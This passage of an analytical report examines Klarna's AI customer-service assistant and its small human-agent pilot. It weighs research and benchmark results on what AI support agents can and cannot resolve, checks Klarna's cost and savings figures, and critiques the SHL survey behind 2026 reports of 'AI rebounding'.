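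At the SXSW festival in London in June, Siemiatkowski compared human customer service to hand-stitched clothing, which people will pay more for than mass-produced items. Human service was "always going to be a VIP thing", he said, according to ITPro's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski might be calming his tone on AI replacement*. PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption* reported that Klarna would use AI to remove boring manual work but also promise customers "a human connection".

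This is hard to reconcile with his promise to Bloomberg a month earlier that every customer who wanted a human would get one, because a VIP service is normally reserved for a few. ITPro worried about a two-tier system in which people have to pay to talk to a person, though it acknowledged that he had not explained how the service would work. In an interview with Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future*, he predicted that customers might pay a premium for a real person, which gives some grounds for the worry.

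He was probably predicting how customers would come to value human service, not announcing a charge at Klarna. Customer Experience Dive reported that he repeated the VIP comparison on a podcast in early 2026, but said Klarna had to offer human contact to "everyone who wants" it.

Klarna's promise of a human agent was also less new than the coverage suggested. Siemiatkowski told CBS News in early 2024 that it was important to keep giving people that option, and about 30% of customers were bypassing the AI assistant at the time. In 2025, Klarna planned to change who the human agents were and how it hired them.

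### What Klarna did not change

Klarna kept using the AI assistant and did not reduce its role. Nordstrom said in May 2025 that the assistant still handled two thirds of customer inquiries, the same share Klarna had reported for chats in the assistant's first month.

There is also no sign that Klarna called back anyone it had dismissed. VICE's *This Company Replaced Workers With AI* reported that the company was "asking some of those same humans to return", but Siemiatkowski did not say this to Bloomberg, and Klarna advertised the role publicly. A former outsourced agent who spoke Swedish could have applied. But the agents whose work the assistant took over had never been Klarna's employees, so strictly the company could not have rehired them.

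The pilot did not add to Klarna's staff either, because the advert was for a freelance contract. Klarna would recruit the agents directly but not employ them, although Bloomberg called them "employees" and heise described the plan as insourcing, or bringing work back inside a company. Edgecliffe-Johnson reported in June that Klarna was losing 10 to 15 employees a week through attrition. At that rate, it lost at least as many people each working day as the pilot had agents in May.

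### Criticism of the freelance contract

The contract also drew criticism. Payment Expert described agents who accept queries on demand without a permanent contract or the usual workplace protections, and reported that critics saw this as shifting financial risk onto the workers. It said European labour unions and digital rights campaigners were sharply critical, but it named none of them. Gizmodo suggested the choice was between "exploitative work" and no work at all. Fisher noted that Uber's drivers, as independent contractors, often go without sick pay and a guaranteed minimum wage.

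Nordstrom said Klarna was offering "competitive pay and full flexibility to attract the best", and wanted highly educated students, professionals and entrepreneurs who would both serve customers and give feedback on its products. According to the advert, agents could choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden.

Klarna has a good case on pay. Even without bonuses, 400 kronor an hour is high for customer service work in Sweden, although freelancers normally have to fund their own holidays, sick days and pensions. Its critics are more persuasive about job security, because Klarna listed no sick pay or holiday pay in the advert and promised no minimum hours. It could therefore offer less work in a month when fewer customers wrote in, without dismissing anyone. Agents also had to supply a headset, a fast internet connection and a Windows computer less than five years old.

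Klarna's own employees have more protection than freelancers. In November 2023, after two other unions had threatened to strike, Klarna Bank signed a collective agreement with the finance union Finansförbundet. The following spring, the union's new branch at the bank secured a general pay rise of 2%, according to Finansförbundet's *From Chaos to Collective Bargaining*. The branch later won equal compensation for standby time for employees in all positions. Such an agreement would not ordinarily cover freelancers, who would have to negotiate for themselves.

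How much this matters depends on who takes the work. A law student who wants a few evening shifts gives up little, and may prefer them to a fixed rota. For an outsourced agent, the alternative is a job at the contractor, which usually pays less but comes with an employer. The pilot had only two agents, so hardly anyone faced that choice. But Siemiatkowski wanted to replace a few thousand outsourced agents this way, which would turn their ordinary jobs into freelance work.

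The arrangement may also be a poor fit for the cases Klarna wanted people to handle. Fisher wondered whether a gig model suited agents whose work was becoming more complex. A freelancer can answer a single question at any hour, but a dispute takes longer, and an agent who chooses their own hours may not be working when the shop replies. Another agent then has to pick up the case from the notes, or the customer has to explain the problem again.

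## Which support requests AI agents resolve and which need a person

Research from outside Klarna largely supports Siemiatkowski's view that AI suits basic tasks and people suit complex ones, but the number of steps in a request is a poor guide to who should handle it. AI agents, language models that can chat and also look up and change a company's records, now resolve many requests that take several steps. A one-line question may still need a person if the company's rules and records don't answer it.

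### How AI support agents fail

Some requests are hard because the agent has to keep track of a lot. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) lists the usual reasons: the customer has several goals that depend on each other, gives a second choice in case the first is unavailable, has to confirm something along the way, or wants the company to change its records. An AI agent with the right information could in principle handle all of these. Some other requests would be no easier with more information of the same kind.

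If the shopper who returned a jacket after two instalments had worn it for an hour, a shop that accepts only "unused" goods could reasonably accept or refuse the return. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on similar gaps in Amazon's return policy. It has 40 cases, each with more than one defensible outcome, and pairs each case with ten simulated customers. The four models tested often reached different outcomes in identical cases. Two people who judged which outcomes were plausible in ten of the cases also disagreed substantially. These cases have no single right answer for a human agent to find, so the company needs someone with the authority to choose an outcome and defend it.

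The records can also conflict. A shopper may have a postal receipt for a return that the shop has no record of, and neither the receipt nor the shop's records show where the jacket is. The AI agent then has to collect more evidence or decide whom to believe, and it may just believe the customer. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank customer who claims that the bank has approved all his disputes, although its system has just shown that one is still under review. Many AI agents acted on his claim without checking it. This habit is especially costly in fraud cases, because a thief who has taken over an account will also sound sure of the facts.

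Sometimes the rules are clear but a good agent would bend them, for instance by waiving a late fee for someone who was in hospital. An AI agent can also waive the fee, but the company has to decide how much money the agent may give away based on a story it cannot check. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that machines struggle to be creative while staying within limits (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*). Lucy Beaumont of the assessment company SHL added that angry customers want a human to listen to them.

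An AI agent may also fail a case that it usually handles well, because language models generate text partly at random and the same request can lead to different actions. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each case has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of getting eight independent cases in a row right. Klarna's AI assistant was handling 1.3 million cases a month in May 2025, and at the same success rate it would fail 130,000 of them.

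If the agent always fails the same tenth of cases, the company can learn to recognise them and send them to people. If every case has the same one in ten chance of going wrong, the company has to check the results, because sorting cases in advance won't help.

### Field experiments in support centres

In the best-known field study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined human technical support agents who received suggestions from an AI program as they chatted with customers. Productivity rose by 15%, and by up to 30% among less experienced agents, while the most skilled gained little, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The human agents stayed in charge of every conversation, so the results don't show how customers fare when AI works alone.

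*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment from early 2024 at Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. Access to AI suggestions shortened chats by 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.04 points out of five. The effects were small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the best-rated fifth of agents, using the tool lowered ratings and increased repeat inquiries, apparently because it disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

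A later experiment at Taobao is closer to Klarna's situation, because the AI agent talked to customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2024 Alibaba randomly assigned 302 support workers to supervise the AI agent alongside their ordinary chats, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The AI agent took only standardised problems, about 6% of chats. Supervisors could take over at any time, and a monitoring program transferred chats to them when it detected a frustrated customer or a problem beyond the AI agent's ability.

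For the standardised problems, customers' ratings were 0.41 points lower than in the control group, but repeat inquiries within seven days did not clearly increase. The table groups the AI agent's 11,069 chats by how they ended and compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat inquiries | Rating out of five |
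|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |
| Program handed over a problem beyond the AI agent | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Program handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

(Wang and colleagues measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which gives a fall of 64.6% in the first row. The correct conversion is about 48%.)

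Handing a chat to a person worked well when the AI agent had reached the limit of its ability. Customers waited longer but were as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start. Handovers worked badly once customers were frustrated. The human workers who took over these chats wrote fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution, perhaps because the case already seemed hopeless. Alibaba also paid them per chat for this work, without the quality bonus they could earn on their other chats.

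However, the comparison probably overstates the harm. The program selected these chats because the customer was upset, while the matched human chats included many satisfied customers. Some of the upset customers would have been unhappy even if a person had handled their chats.

Most of the fall in ratings came from the chats that the AI agent finished alone. These made up 35% of the total, and their ratings fell by an average of 0.86 points, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall drop. They should have been the easiest cases, and the customers were no more likely to write in again. Wang and colleagues think that customers disliked the way the AI agent communicated. If so, people can resent an AI agent even when it solves a simple problem, which does not fit Klarna's explanation very well.

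The AI agent finished 3,874 chats alone, about 0.6% of all chats in the experiment. Even for the workers who supervised it, the share was about 2% while it was running, far below the two thirds that Klarna reported for its assistant. But an older chatbot had already handled the easiest requests, and Alibaba was cautious about which of the rest it let the AI agent try.

### Why the averages can look good

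Across all chats in the experiment, Alibaba's service got 3% faster, with no significant change in ratings. A manager looking only at these totals would have missed the 0.41-point drop in ratings for the AI agent's chats. Those chats were too few to move the average much, and customers with non-standard problems gave ratings 0.09 points higher because the human workers could give them more attention. Weighted by the number of chats, the two effects are −0.02 and +0.09, and their sum is close to the small overall change of +0.06 that Wang and colleagues estimated.

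The same thing can happen when AI handles most support requests. In the invented example below, a company with 1,000 customers introduces an AI agent that answers simple questions quickly but delays hard cases before passing them to a person.

| | Customers | Satisfied before | Satisfied after | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 800 | 80% | 85% | 10 | 2 |
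| Hard cases | 200 | 60% | 40% | 30 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 76% | 76% | 14 | 10.6 |

Average satisfaction stays the same and the average time falls by about a quarter, but the number of dissatisfied customers with hard cases rises from 80 to 120. A company could therefore announce faster service at the same level of satisfaction while its chief executive complained of lower quality, and both statements would be true.

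This could reconcile Klarna's steady satisfaction figures with Siemiatkowski's remarks in May 2025, but Klarna has not published the separate scores that would confirm it. Low response rates add to the problem, since only 17% of the Taobao chats received a rating and customers who give up halfway may not stay to leave one.

### Tests with a policy and a set of tools

Field experiments take years to publish, so the AI agents in them are old by the time the results appear. Laboratory tests are quicker, and the most widely used family of them began with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds AI support agents. A language model plays a customer with a request, and the AI agent has to follow a written policy and use software tools to change an airline's or a shop's records. The agent passes if the records end up in the correct state.

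In 2024 the best models passed fewer than half of these tasks. When they tried each retail task eight times, they succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Some of the failures came from faults in the test. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Models have since improved a lot. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *XYEval* that five models from 2026 scored between 86% and 91% on the successor test, τ²-bench, which also covers telecoms support.

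Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, then had the simulated customer suggest a wrong remedy along with the request, for example by recalling that an upgrade to business class would solve the problem. Although the customer would drop the idea if the AI agent objected, scores fell to between 54% and 79%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the five models on the ordinary tasks, fell from 91% to 67%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 89% to 79%. Instructing the models to watch for such mistakes helped only partly. Real customers often have a theory about what went wrong, so the ordinary scores probably overstate how well AI agents would handle their requests.

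The test closest to Klarna's business is τ-Banking, which Shi and colleagues introduced in March 2026. It simulates customer support at a financial technology company whose products include "buy now, pay later" plans. The company's rules fill 698 documents, and an average task requires an agent to use information from about 19 of them and take between nine and ten actions. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the company automatically refuses an increase while a dispute is pending. Many AI agents failed because they handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

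The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only 39.7%. Unjustified assumptions and inefficient searches accounted for about 23% of failures, and confusion about how the bank's products affected each other accounted for a further 14.5%.

Later models roughly doubled the best score in nine months. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* page lists GPT-5.5 at 37.4%, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page showed Qwen3.8 Max in the lead with 51.3% at the start of December 2026. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ran the test separately, so the scores may not be exactly comparable.

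Sierra also measured consistency, and GPT-5.5 solved 20.6% of the tasks four times in a row. If it had had the same 37.4% chance of success on every task, that figure would have been 0.374^4, or about 2%. It must therefore have been far more reliable on some tasks than on others, which helps a company that wants to sort cases in advance. But it solved many tasks only some of the time. After one success, the chance of three more on the same task was only 20.6/37.4, or 55%, so a single successful trial would be a poor reason to trust the AI agent with that type of case.

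Shi and colleagues made their tasks difficult on purpose, so these scores don't mean that an AI agent would fail half of Klarna's customers. Someone who wants to know when the next payment is due doesn't need information from 19 documents. Reviewers confirmed that each task was solvable, but that doesn't show how often a busy human agent would solve it. The scores also come from simulated customers, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

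### What newer models change

Siemiatkowski made his judgement in May 2025, when models were considerably weaker. Since then, they have improved most at finding the right rule, carrying out a long series of steps, and doing both consistently. A case that was too complex for an AI agent in 2025 because it involved several orders and a long policy may well be routine by late 2026. This supports his prediction at the time that the AI assistant would take on harder cases.

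AI has also improved quickly at phone support. *τ-Voice* compares written and spoken support on the same kinds of tasks. GPT-5 solved 85% in writing, while voice agents solved 31% to 51% even with clear audio. Sierra reports that the best voice agents have since risen from about 45% of the written score to about 79%. Companies that kept people on the phones in 2025 because AI could not handle speech well enough now have less reason to do so.

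Other limits depend more on the company than on the model. In *Beyond IVR* (2026), smaller models followed company policy better than larger ones when the software gave them the procedure one step at a time. Ni and colleagues point out that their AI tool gave human agents no new powers to solve problems, which may be why repeat inquiries did not fall. If a shop takes three weeks to confirm a return, Klarna's customer will probably write in again even if the first answer was good. Klarna could reduce those messages by changing its arrangements with shops or letting the AI assistant pause payments for longer.

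Klarna is legally responsible for a wrongly refused refund whether a person or a program refused it. EU data protection law also generally lets people ask for human review of significant decisions that software makes alone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. More accurate models would make fewer mistakes, but Klarna would still be responsible for them and would still need people to review contested decisions.

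Changes in customers' trust and in their wish for a person are harder to predict. Some people ask for a human because earlier chatbots wasted their time, and they may stop asking once AI agents reliably solve their problems. The low ratings at Taobao might also improve, since newer models write better than those of August 2024. But a customer who believes the company has treated them unfairly may want a person who can admit the mistake and take responsibility for correcting it. A more capable model would not necessarily satisfy that wish, and it may make the customer more suspicious if it argues the company's side well.

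If AI agents take over the long but well-documented cases, disputes, suspected fraud and upset customers will make up a larger share of the work left to people. Those cases need to reach a person early. At Taobao, ratings fell less and repeat inquiries seem to have become rarer when supervisors stepped in on their own judgement, before the program had flagged a problem. Making customers argue with an AI agent first may save staff some time, but the customers who then reach a person are angrier and harder to help.

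## Klarna's AI and human support from June 2025 to November 2026

According to Klarna, its AI assistant did more work after the May 2025 interview. On 18 November 2025, in Klarna's first earnings call as a listed company, Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of about 853 full-time jobs, up from about 700, and had saved $60 million (Klarna, 2025).

That is growth of 22% in 21 months. Customer Experience Dive (2025) dated the figure of 700 to the beginning of 2025, which makes the growth look faster than it was. Klarna published that figure in February 2024, and by May 2025 Siemiatkowski was already citing about 800.

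### The 853 agents and the $60 million

The rise from 700 to 853 doesn't show that the assistant was handling a larger share of customers' problems. Klarna had 114 million active consumers in the third quarter of 2025, 32% more than a year before. If new customers had needed help as often as existing ones, the assistant's workload would have grown by more than 22% without any change in its share. Either new customers asked for help less often, or human agents took on more than their usual share of the extra work. Siemiatkowski had said in May that the assistant was moving on to harder cases. The 853 figure supports that claim only if Klarna counts a hard case as more work than an easy one, and the company did not explain its method when it announced the 700 figure.

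Dividing $60 million by 853 gives about $70,000 per agent, compared with $57,000 in the 2024 forecast. The two figures are comparable only if both cover one year. The 2024 forecast did, but Siemiatkowski gave no period for the $60 million, and Customer Experience Dive wrote that the assistant "has saved" that much, which sounds like a running total.

The $60 million is more likely an annual saving than a total since the launch, though Klarna's figures don't settle it. Klarna had said the assistant saved more than $39 million in its first year. If $60 million was the total, only about $21 million of it came from the first nine months of 2025, or $28 million a year. The annual saving would then have fallen by more than a quarter while the assistant's workload grew, which is hard to explain. If it was a total, the assistant had saved about $36 million a year on average, slightly less than Klarna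 forecast.

If the savings figure is annual, the saving per agent was 23% higher than forecast. Exchange rates probably explain some of the difference, because Klarna reports in dollars but pays many of its costs in other currencies, and the dollar had weakened. Contractors may also have raised their prices.

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted to cost containment" and was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment", because customers complained of generic answers and the assistant could not handle more nuanced questions. She also wondered how far Klarna had managed its savings figures with the share listing in mind. Klarna repeated to investors its February 2024 claim that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents.

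Leggett's suspicion about the timing is reasonable, but Customer Experience Dive was wrong to report that Klarna had laid off customer service staff with institutional knowledge, since those agents were outsourced.

### What Klarna reported in 2026

Klarna appears to have stopped giving these figures in 2026. In Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), the full earnings release filed with the American regulator in February, Siemiatkowski and the chief financial officer, Niclas Neglen, both credited AI with lower costs, but neither updated the 853 or the $60 million. Klarna also left the figures out of its press releases for the first and second quarters of 2026. Those omissions are weaker evidence of a change, because the November 2025 press release didn't include the figures either, and Siemiatkowski gave them on the call instead.

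The company was also talking less about AI in general. In the headline of its November 2025 press release, Klarna (2025) called itself an "AI-Powered Digital Bank". Six months later, in their prepared remarks for Klarna's *KLAR Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Siemiatkowski and Neglen spoke about payment partners, lending and the Klarna Card, and neither mentioned AI.

Klarna continued to publish its revenue per employee, which was $1.1 million in November 2025, $1.24 million in February 2026 and nearly $1.4 million in May. This measure cannot replace the older figures because it excludes the outsourced agents.

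### Customer service costs

Klarna's accounts include a line for "customer service and operations", so readers can check the savings without counting agents. The annual figures below come from the February 2026 release, and the 2025 figures are unaudited.

| Year | Customer service and operations | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $240 million | $2,276 million | 10.5% |
| 2024 | $203 million | $2,811 million | 7.2% |
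| 2025 | $207 million | $3,509 million | 5.9% |

After falling in 2024, Klarna's costs rose by $4 million in 2025, although its number of active consumers grew by 28% that year.

Klarna's accounts are consistent with its claim that the assistant saved $60 million in 2025, but they can't confirm it. Without that saving, Klarna would have spent about $267 million, 11% more than in 2023, which is plausible for a company growing this fast. Savings of $30 million or $90 million would also be plausible.

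The fall in service costs as a share of revenue is less impressive than it looks. If these costs had grown in line with revenue since 2023, Klarna would have spent $370 million on service in 2025, $163 million more than it did. Even on the generous reading, Klarna credits the assistant with little more than a third of that gap. About a third of the new revenue was interest, and a customer who borrows twice as much pays more interest but probably doesn't contact customer service twice as often.

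The quarterly figures show a change after the end of 2025. Where Klarna published only a growth rate for revenue or active consumers, the table gives a number calculated back from the following year's figure.

| Quarter | Customer service and operations | Share of revenue | Cost per active consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | $44 million | 6.2% | $0.51 |
| Q4 2024 | $54 million | 6.9% | $0.59 |
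| Q1 2025 | $51 million | 7.3% | $0.52 |
| Q2 2025 | $51 million | 6.2% | $0.46 |
| Q3 2025 | $53 million | 5.9% | $0.46 |
| Q4 2025 | $52 million | 4.8% | $0.44 |
| Q1 2026 | $55 million | 5.4% | $0.46 |
| Q2 2026 | $58 million | 5.6% | $0.48 |

Costs stayed between $51 million and $53 million a quarter throughout 2025, then rose to $55 million in the first quarter of 2026, as Klarna (2026) reported in May, and $58 million in the second. The second-quarter figure was 14% higher than a year earlier, while active consumers had grown by only 8%, according to Klarna's (2026) second-quarter results. The cost per active consumer had therefore begun to rise again, by about 5% in a year.

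Klarna's customer service cost per transaction was still falling. The company put it at $0.19 in early 2025, and it works out to about $0.17 at the 3.8 million transactions a day Klarna was processing by mid-2026. Customers were also buying more often. The Klarna Card had 6.5 million active users, up from 1.3 million a year before, and someone who pays for lunch with it is unlikely to need help with a return. A lower cost per transaction can therefore reflect a change in what people buy, so it is weak evidence of how well the AI assistant works.

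Klarna (2026) reported in November that revenue rose by 12% in the third quarter of 2026 and the number of active consumers by 7%, to 122 million. If revenue keeps growing at this slower rate and service costs keep rising by 14% a year, those costs will take up a growing share of revenue.

The cost line is also an imperfect measure of what Klarna spends on agents. It includes payments in shares, which a contractor's agents would not normally receive, so it covers some of Klarna's own employees. In the last quarter of 2024 it also included $5 million for "restructuring and other". With these items included, the cost fell by 4% between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, from $54 million to $52 million. Klarna reported that without them the cost rose by 10%, or by 2% after also removing the effect of exchange rates.

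Customer Experience Dive used the adjusted figures when it compared the $60 million saving with a rise in quarterly costs from $42 million to $50 million. Both can be true, because a company can spend more than before and still less than it would otherwise have spent. Klarna's costs had risen by 19%, but it had 32% more customers.

It is also unclear where Klarna records the cost of the assistant. Language model fees and the pay of the engineers who maintain the assistant may fall under "technology and product development", where spending rose from $389 million in 2023 to $486 million in 2025. If so, moving work from agents to AI would reduce reported customer service costs by more than Klarna saved. But the assistant may account for little of the $97 million increase. Neglen attributed the growth in the last quarter of 2025 to engineering capacity and the company's core platform.

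### How many human agents Klarna recruited

The programme for recruiting human agents had two people in May 2025 and seems to have stayed small. In November 2026 a Klarna spokesperson told Fortune that human agents were needed "for complex, sensitive cases" (Hong, 2026, *'AI rebounding'*). The company had begun directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people to identify where the "human touch" was most valuable to customers.

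That plan is far more modest than the one Siemiatkowski described to Bloomberg, when he hoped the new agents would eventually replace a few thousand outsourced ones. Klarna is still finding out where people are most useful, so this is a trial. In the statement, "began" could refer to the 2025 pilot or to later recruitment, and "hiring" could mean employment or the freelance contracts Klarna first advertised.

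If the small number were 100, for example, it would be about 5% of the roughly 2,000 outsourced agents Klarna used in early 2024, and less than an eighth of the work Klarna credits to the AI assistant.

A programme of that size would also be too small to show in Klarna's accounts, because the company rounds its quarterly costs to the nearest million dollars. At the basic rate in the 2025 advert, a full-time agent costs about $19,000 a year more than an outsourced one. Replacing 100 outsourced agents would therefore add $1.9 million a year, or less than half a million dollars a quarter.

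On the November 2025 call, Siemiatkowski said that AI was making Klarna more efficient, so it had no plans to increase its operating costs. It might hire a few people, but not enough to raise the total. He was talking about the whole company, but it would have been an odd thing to tell investors shortly before replacing contractors with a large and more expensive workforce.

Klarna was still using the contractors at the end of 2025, according to its annual report, and may have bought more work from them in 2026. Its quarterly service costs rose by $7 million between mid-2025 and mid-2026. That is $28 million a year, enough to pay for about 490 outsourced agents at the 2024 rate, but exchange rates, higher prices and spending on Klarna's own operations staff could also explain the increase. If Klarna did add substantial human support after May 2025, it probably did so through its contractors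 rather than the new programme.

Klarna was meanwhile giving AI new kinds of work. Its press release *From returns to restaurant bookings* (17 November 2026) announced a shopping assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys products and handles chores such as returns. Klarna opened a waiting list the same day.

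## The surveys behind the 2026 reports on AI rebounding

SHL, a British company that develops tests for job applicants and employees, introduced the term "AI rebounding" on 29 October 2026 together with a survey of workers. The term means that an employer replaces a worker with AI and later asks the same worker to come back. "AI boomerang" is an older and broader term. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* used it in June 2026, and journalists apply it to any company that refills jobs it had cut because of AI. If an insurer replaces 50 clerks in Ohio with software and hires 20 clerks in Manila a year later, that is an AI boomerang but not AI rebounding, because the insurer asked none of the Ohio clerks to return.

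That autumn, news reports often put figures for the two side by side, although the figures come from different kinds of survey. Bussewitz was more careful than most and wrote that it is hard to know how common such reversals are.

### What SHL asked workers

The research firm Propeller Insights ran the survey online for SHL in June and July 2026. It questioned 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Rebounding* (2026). Among the Americans, 19.1% said they had been laid off or replaced by AI and then asked back by the same employer, as did 13% of the British. That makes about 197 Americans and 131 Britons, or 16% of the 2,036 respondents. Among workers aged 18 to 24, the share was 24%.

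SHL also found that 52% had come across AI rebounding. This includes people who had only heard of it happening, so the figure partly measures publicity.

The survey recorded invitations to return, but not whether any of the 328 people accepted. SHL did ask about their conditions for returning: 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security, and 40% wanted openness about how the employer would use AI in their role. Only 8% would refuse whatever the terms. Among the Americans, 30% wanted an apology or some acknowledgement from the company's leaders, and 6.6% would refuse outright.

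Published accounts differ on who gave these answers. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) attributes them to the people who had been asked back, in both countries combined. Hong calls the same group "returnees", which implies that they had accepted. Tilo (2026), in *AI rebounding will cost more*, attributes the 51% to AI-replaced employees in general, which would include people whose employers never asked them back. The first description fits the numbers well enough. If it is right, the 51% represents about 167 people, with a margin of error of at least five percentage points either way, and the 6.6% of Americans who would refuse represents 13 people.

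SHL's headline said that replaced workers "would demand" higher pay, so these are probably answers to a hypothetical question, not a record of what people negotiated. Most people who change jobs want more money anyway, and distrust of employers is much older than AI. SmarterArticles cites a 1994 study by Sandra Robinson and Denise Rousseau, who followed 128 management graduates for two years and found that 54.8% felt their employer had broken its obligations to them. Without similar answers from workers who lost their jobs for other reasons, it is hard to say how much of the demand for guarantees is due to AI.

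SHL, which published the results in a report called *Talent Mobility at Work in 2026*, has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells the Talent Mobility Solution, which helps employers find out what their staff can do and move them to other roles. Lucy Beaumont, who is in charge of product and design at SHL, said that AI rebounding happens when a company automates a role before properly assessing the person doing it. That may well be true of some companies, but SHL did not test it. Workers usually have no way of knowing how an employer made the original decision, even if they can say whether the employer called.

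### How 19% of workers became 19% of replaced workers

The text of Hong's article correctly gives the main result, 19.1%, as a share of the American respondents. But Fortune's headline, "Nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI are being asked back", presents it as a share of the workers whom AI had replaced.

The headline could be right only if AI had replaced every one of the 1,029 Americans in the survey. The 197 who were asked back would be 79% of the replaced workers if AI had replaced 250 people, for example, or 39% if it had replaced 500. None of the published accounts gives the number of people who were replaced and never asked back, so nobody can calculate the share from them.

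InternetUA's *Майже кожен п’ятий американець, якого замінив ШІ, отримав пропозицію повернутися* (2026) copied the mistake from Fortune the next day, and Edison made the same mistake in *The AI Layoff Experiment Is Backfiring*.

The error probably helped the story, because it makes the result much easier to believe. In the mistaken version, employers want back a fifth of the people they replaced with AI, which is a fairly modest share. SHL's actual result is that AI had replaced nearly a fifth of all employed Americans and that their employers had already changed their minds.

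### How many people that would be

According to SHRM (2026), the American association of human resources managers, 5.1% of US wage and salary jobs is about 7.9 million, so there are about 155 million in total. If SHL's sample represents these workers, 19.1% of them is nearly 30 million people.

Figures for AI job losses usually come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts American employers announce. Hong reported that employers gave AI as a reason for 54,836 cuts in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026. Challenger counted about 1.2 million cuts for all reasons in 2025. Tilo put AI's share of the 2026 cuts at about 21%, which implies a total of some 570,000 by the end of September.

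| | People or jobs |
|---|---|
| SHL's 19.1%, applied to 155 million American jobs | 29.6 million |
| The same, less the 5-point margin of error CNBC gave | 21.9 million |
| All announced job cuts, January 2025 to September 2026 | about 1.8 million |
| AI-attributed job cuts, January 2025 to October 2026 | 176,237 |
| 19.1% of those AI-attributed cuts (the headline's version) | about 34,000 |

SHL's result implies about 170 times as many people as Challenger's count of AI-attributed job cuts. On a like-for-like basis the gap should be even wider, because SHL's figure includes only people whose employers asked them back and dates from the summer, before some of the cuts Challenger counted.

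### What could explain the gap

Challenger certainly misses many AI job cuts, because it counts cuts that employers announce and classifies them by the reasons employers give. A dentist who replaces a receptionist with a booking program doesn't announce a job cut. Neither does a company that stops replacing people who leave, or one that buys fewer hours from a contractor, as Klarna did. Employers can also give another reason, or none, when AI was the real one. Beaumont told Bussewitz that some companies reverse their decisions quietly because shareholders liked the original cuts.

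The count can also be too high, because it can include jobs that were cut without AI taking over the work. According to Bussewitz, companies have announced AI-related cuts to free up money for developing and using the technology.

Unannounced cuts could in principle account for much of the difference. Before the pandemic, American employers laid off or discharged a little over 20 million people a year by the government's count, far more than they announced. But at that rate, SHL's figure of 30 million would mean that AI caused the equivalent of well over a year of all US layoffs, and that employers changed their minds about every one. There was no sign of this while SHL was conducting its survey. Scheid (2026) reported for S&P Global that in mid-July 2026, unemployment was at its lowest in a year and layoffs were below their pre-pandemic level.

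SHL's figure is more likely to be much too high, perhaps partly because of the question's wording, which SmarterArticles paraphrases as "laid off or replaced by AI". A respondent reading quickly could take this to mean laid off for any reason, and many American workers, in construction and car plants for instance, are laid off and called back every year. "Replaced" is also vague. A copywriter whose manager gave the product descriptions to a chatbot, then asked for help when they turned out badly, might truthfully answer yes without having lost a job.

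Some people also answer online surveys carelessly, which distorts the results most when the thing being measured is rare. Challenger's 176,237 cuts are about 0.11% of American jobs. If that were the true share of workers whom AI had replaced and whose employers wanted them back, a sample of 1,029 would include about one of them. If 2% of the others ticked "yes" by mistake, they would add about 20 more, and the survey would overstate the total about twentyfold. Even if the true number were ten times Challenger's count, the mistaken answers would outnumber the correct ones.

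Careless answers at this rate don't account for 197 people, so respondents who read the question loosely probably contributed more. The high figure for young workers is also doubtful, because a 22-year-old has had little time to get a job, lose it to AI and hear from the same employer again. AI may affect junior jobs more than others, which would raise the figure, but a quarter of all employed people under 25 still seems high.

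The sample has a smaller bias. SHL surveyed only people employed in the summer of 2026, so it left out people replaced by AI who were still looking for work. Anyone who had accepted an invitation and kept the job could take part.

Neither source establishes why a particular job disappeared, because SHL relied on what workers believed and Challenger on what employers chose to announce. SHL's survey is reasonable evidence that many workers think something like this has happened to them, but it can't be used to estimate how many people employers have replaced with AI and asked back.

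### What employers say they have restored

Robert Half, a staffing firm, and Careerminds, which advises companies on layoffs, surveyed employers instead. They based their rehiring figures on organisations that had already cut jobs because of AI. This makes the figures more believable, but it also means they don't apply to the whole labour market.

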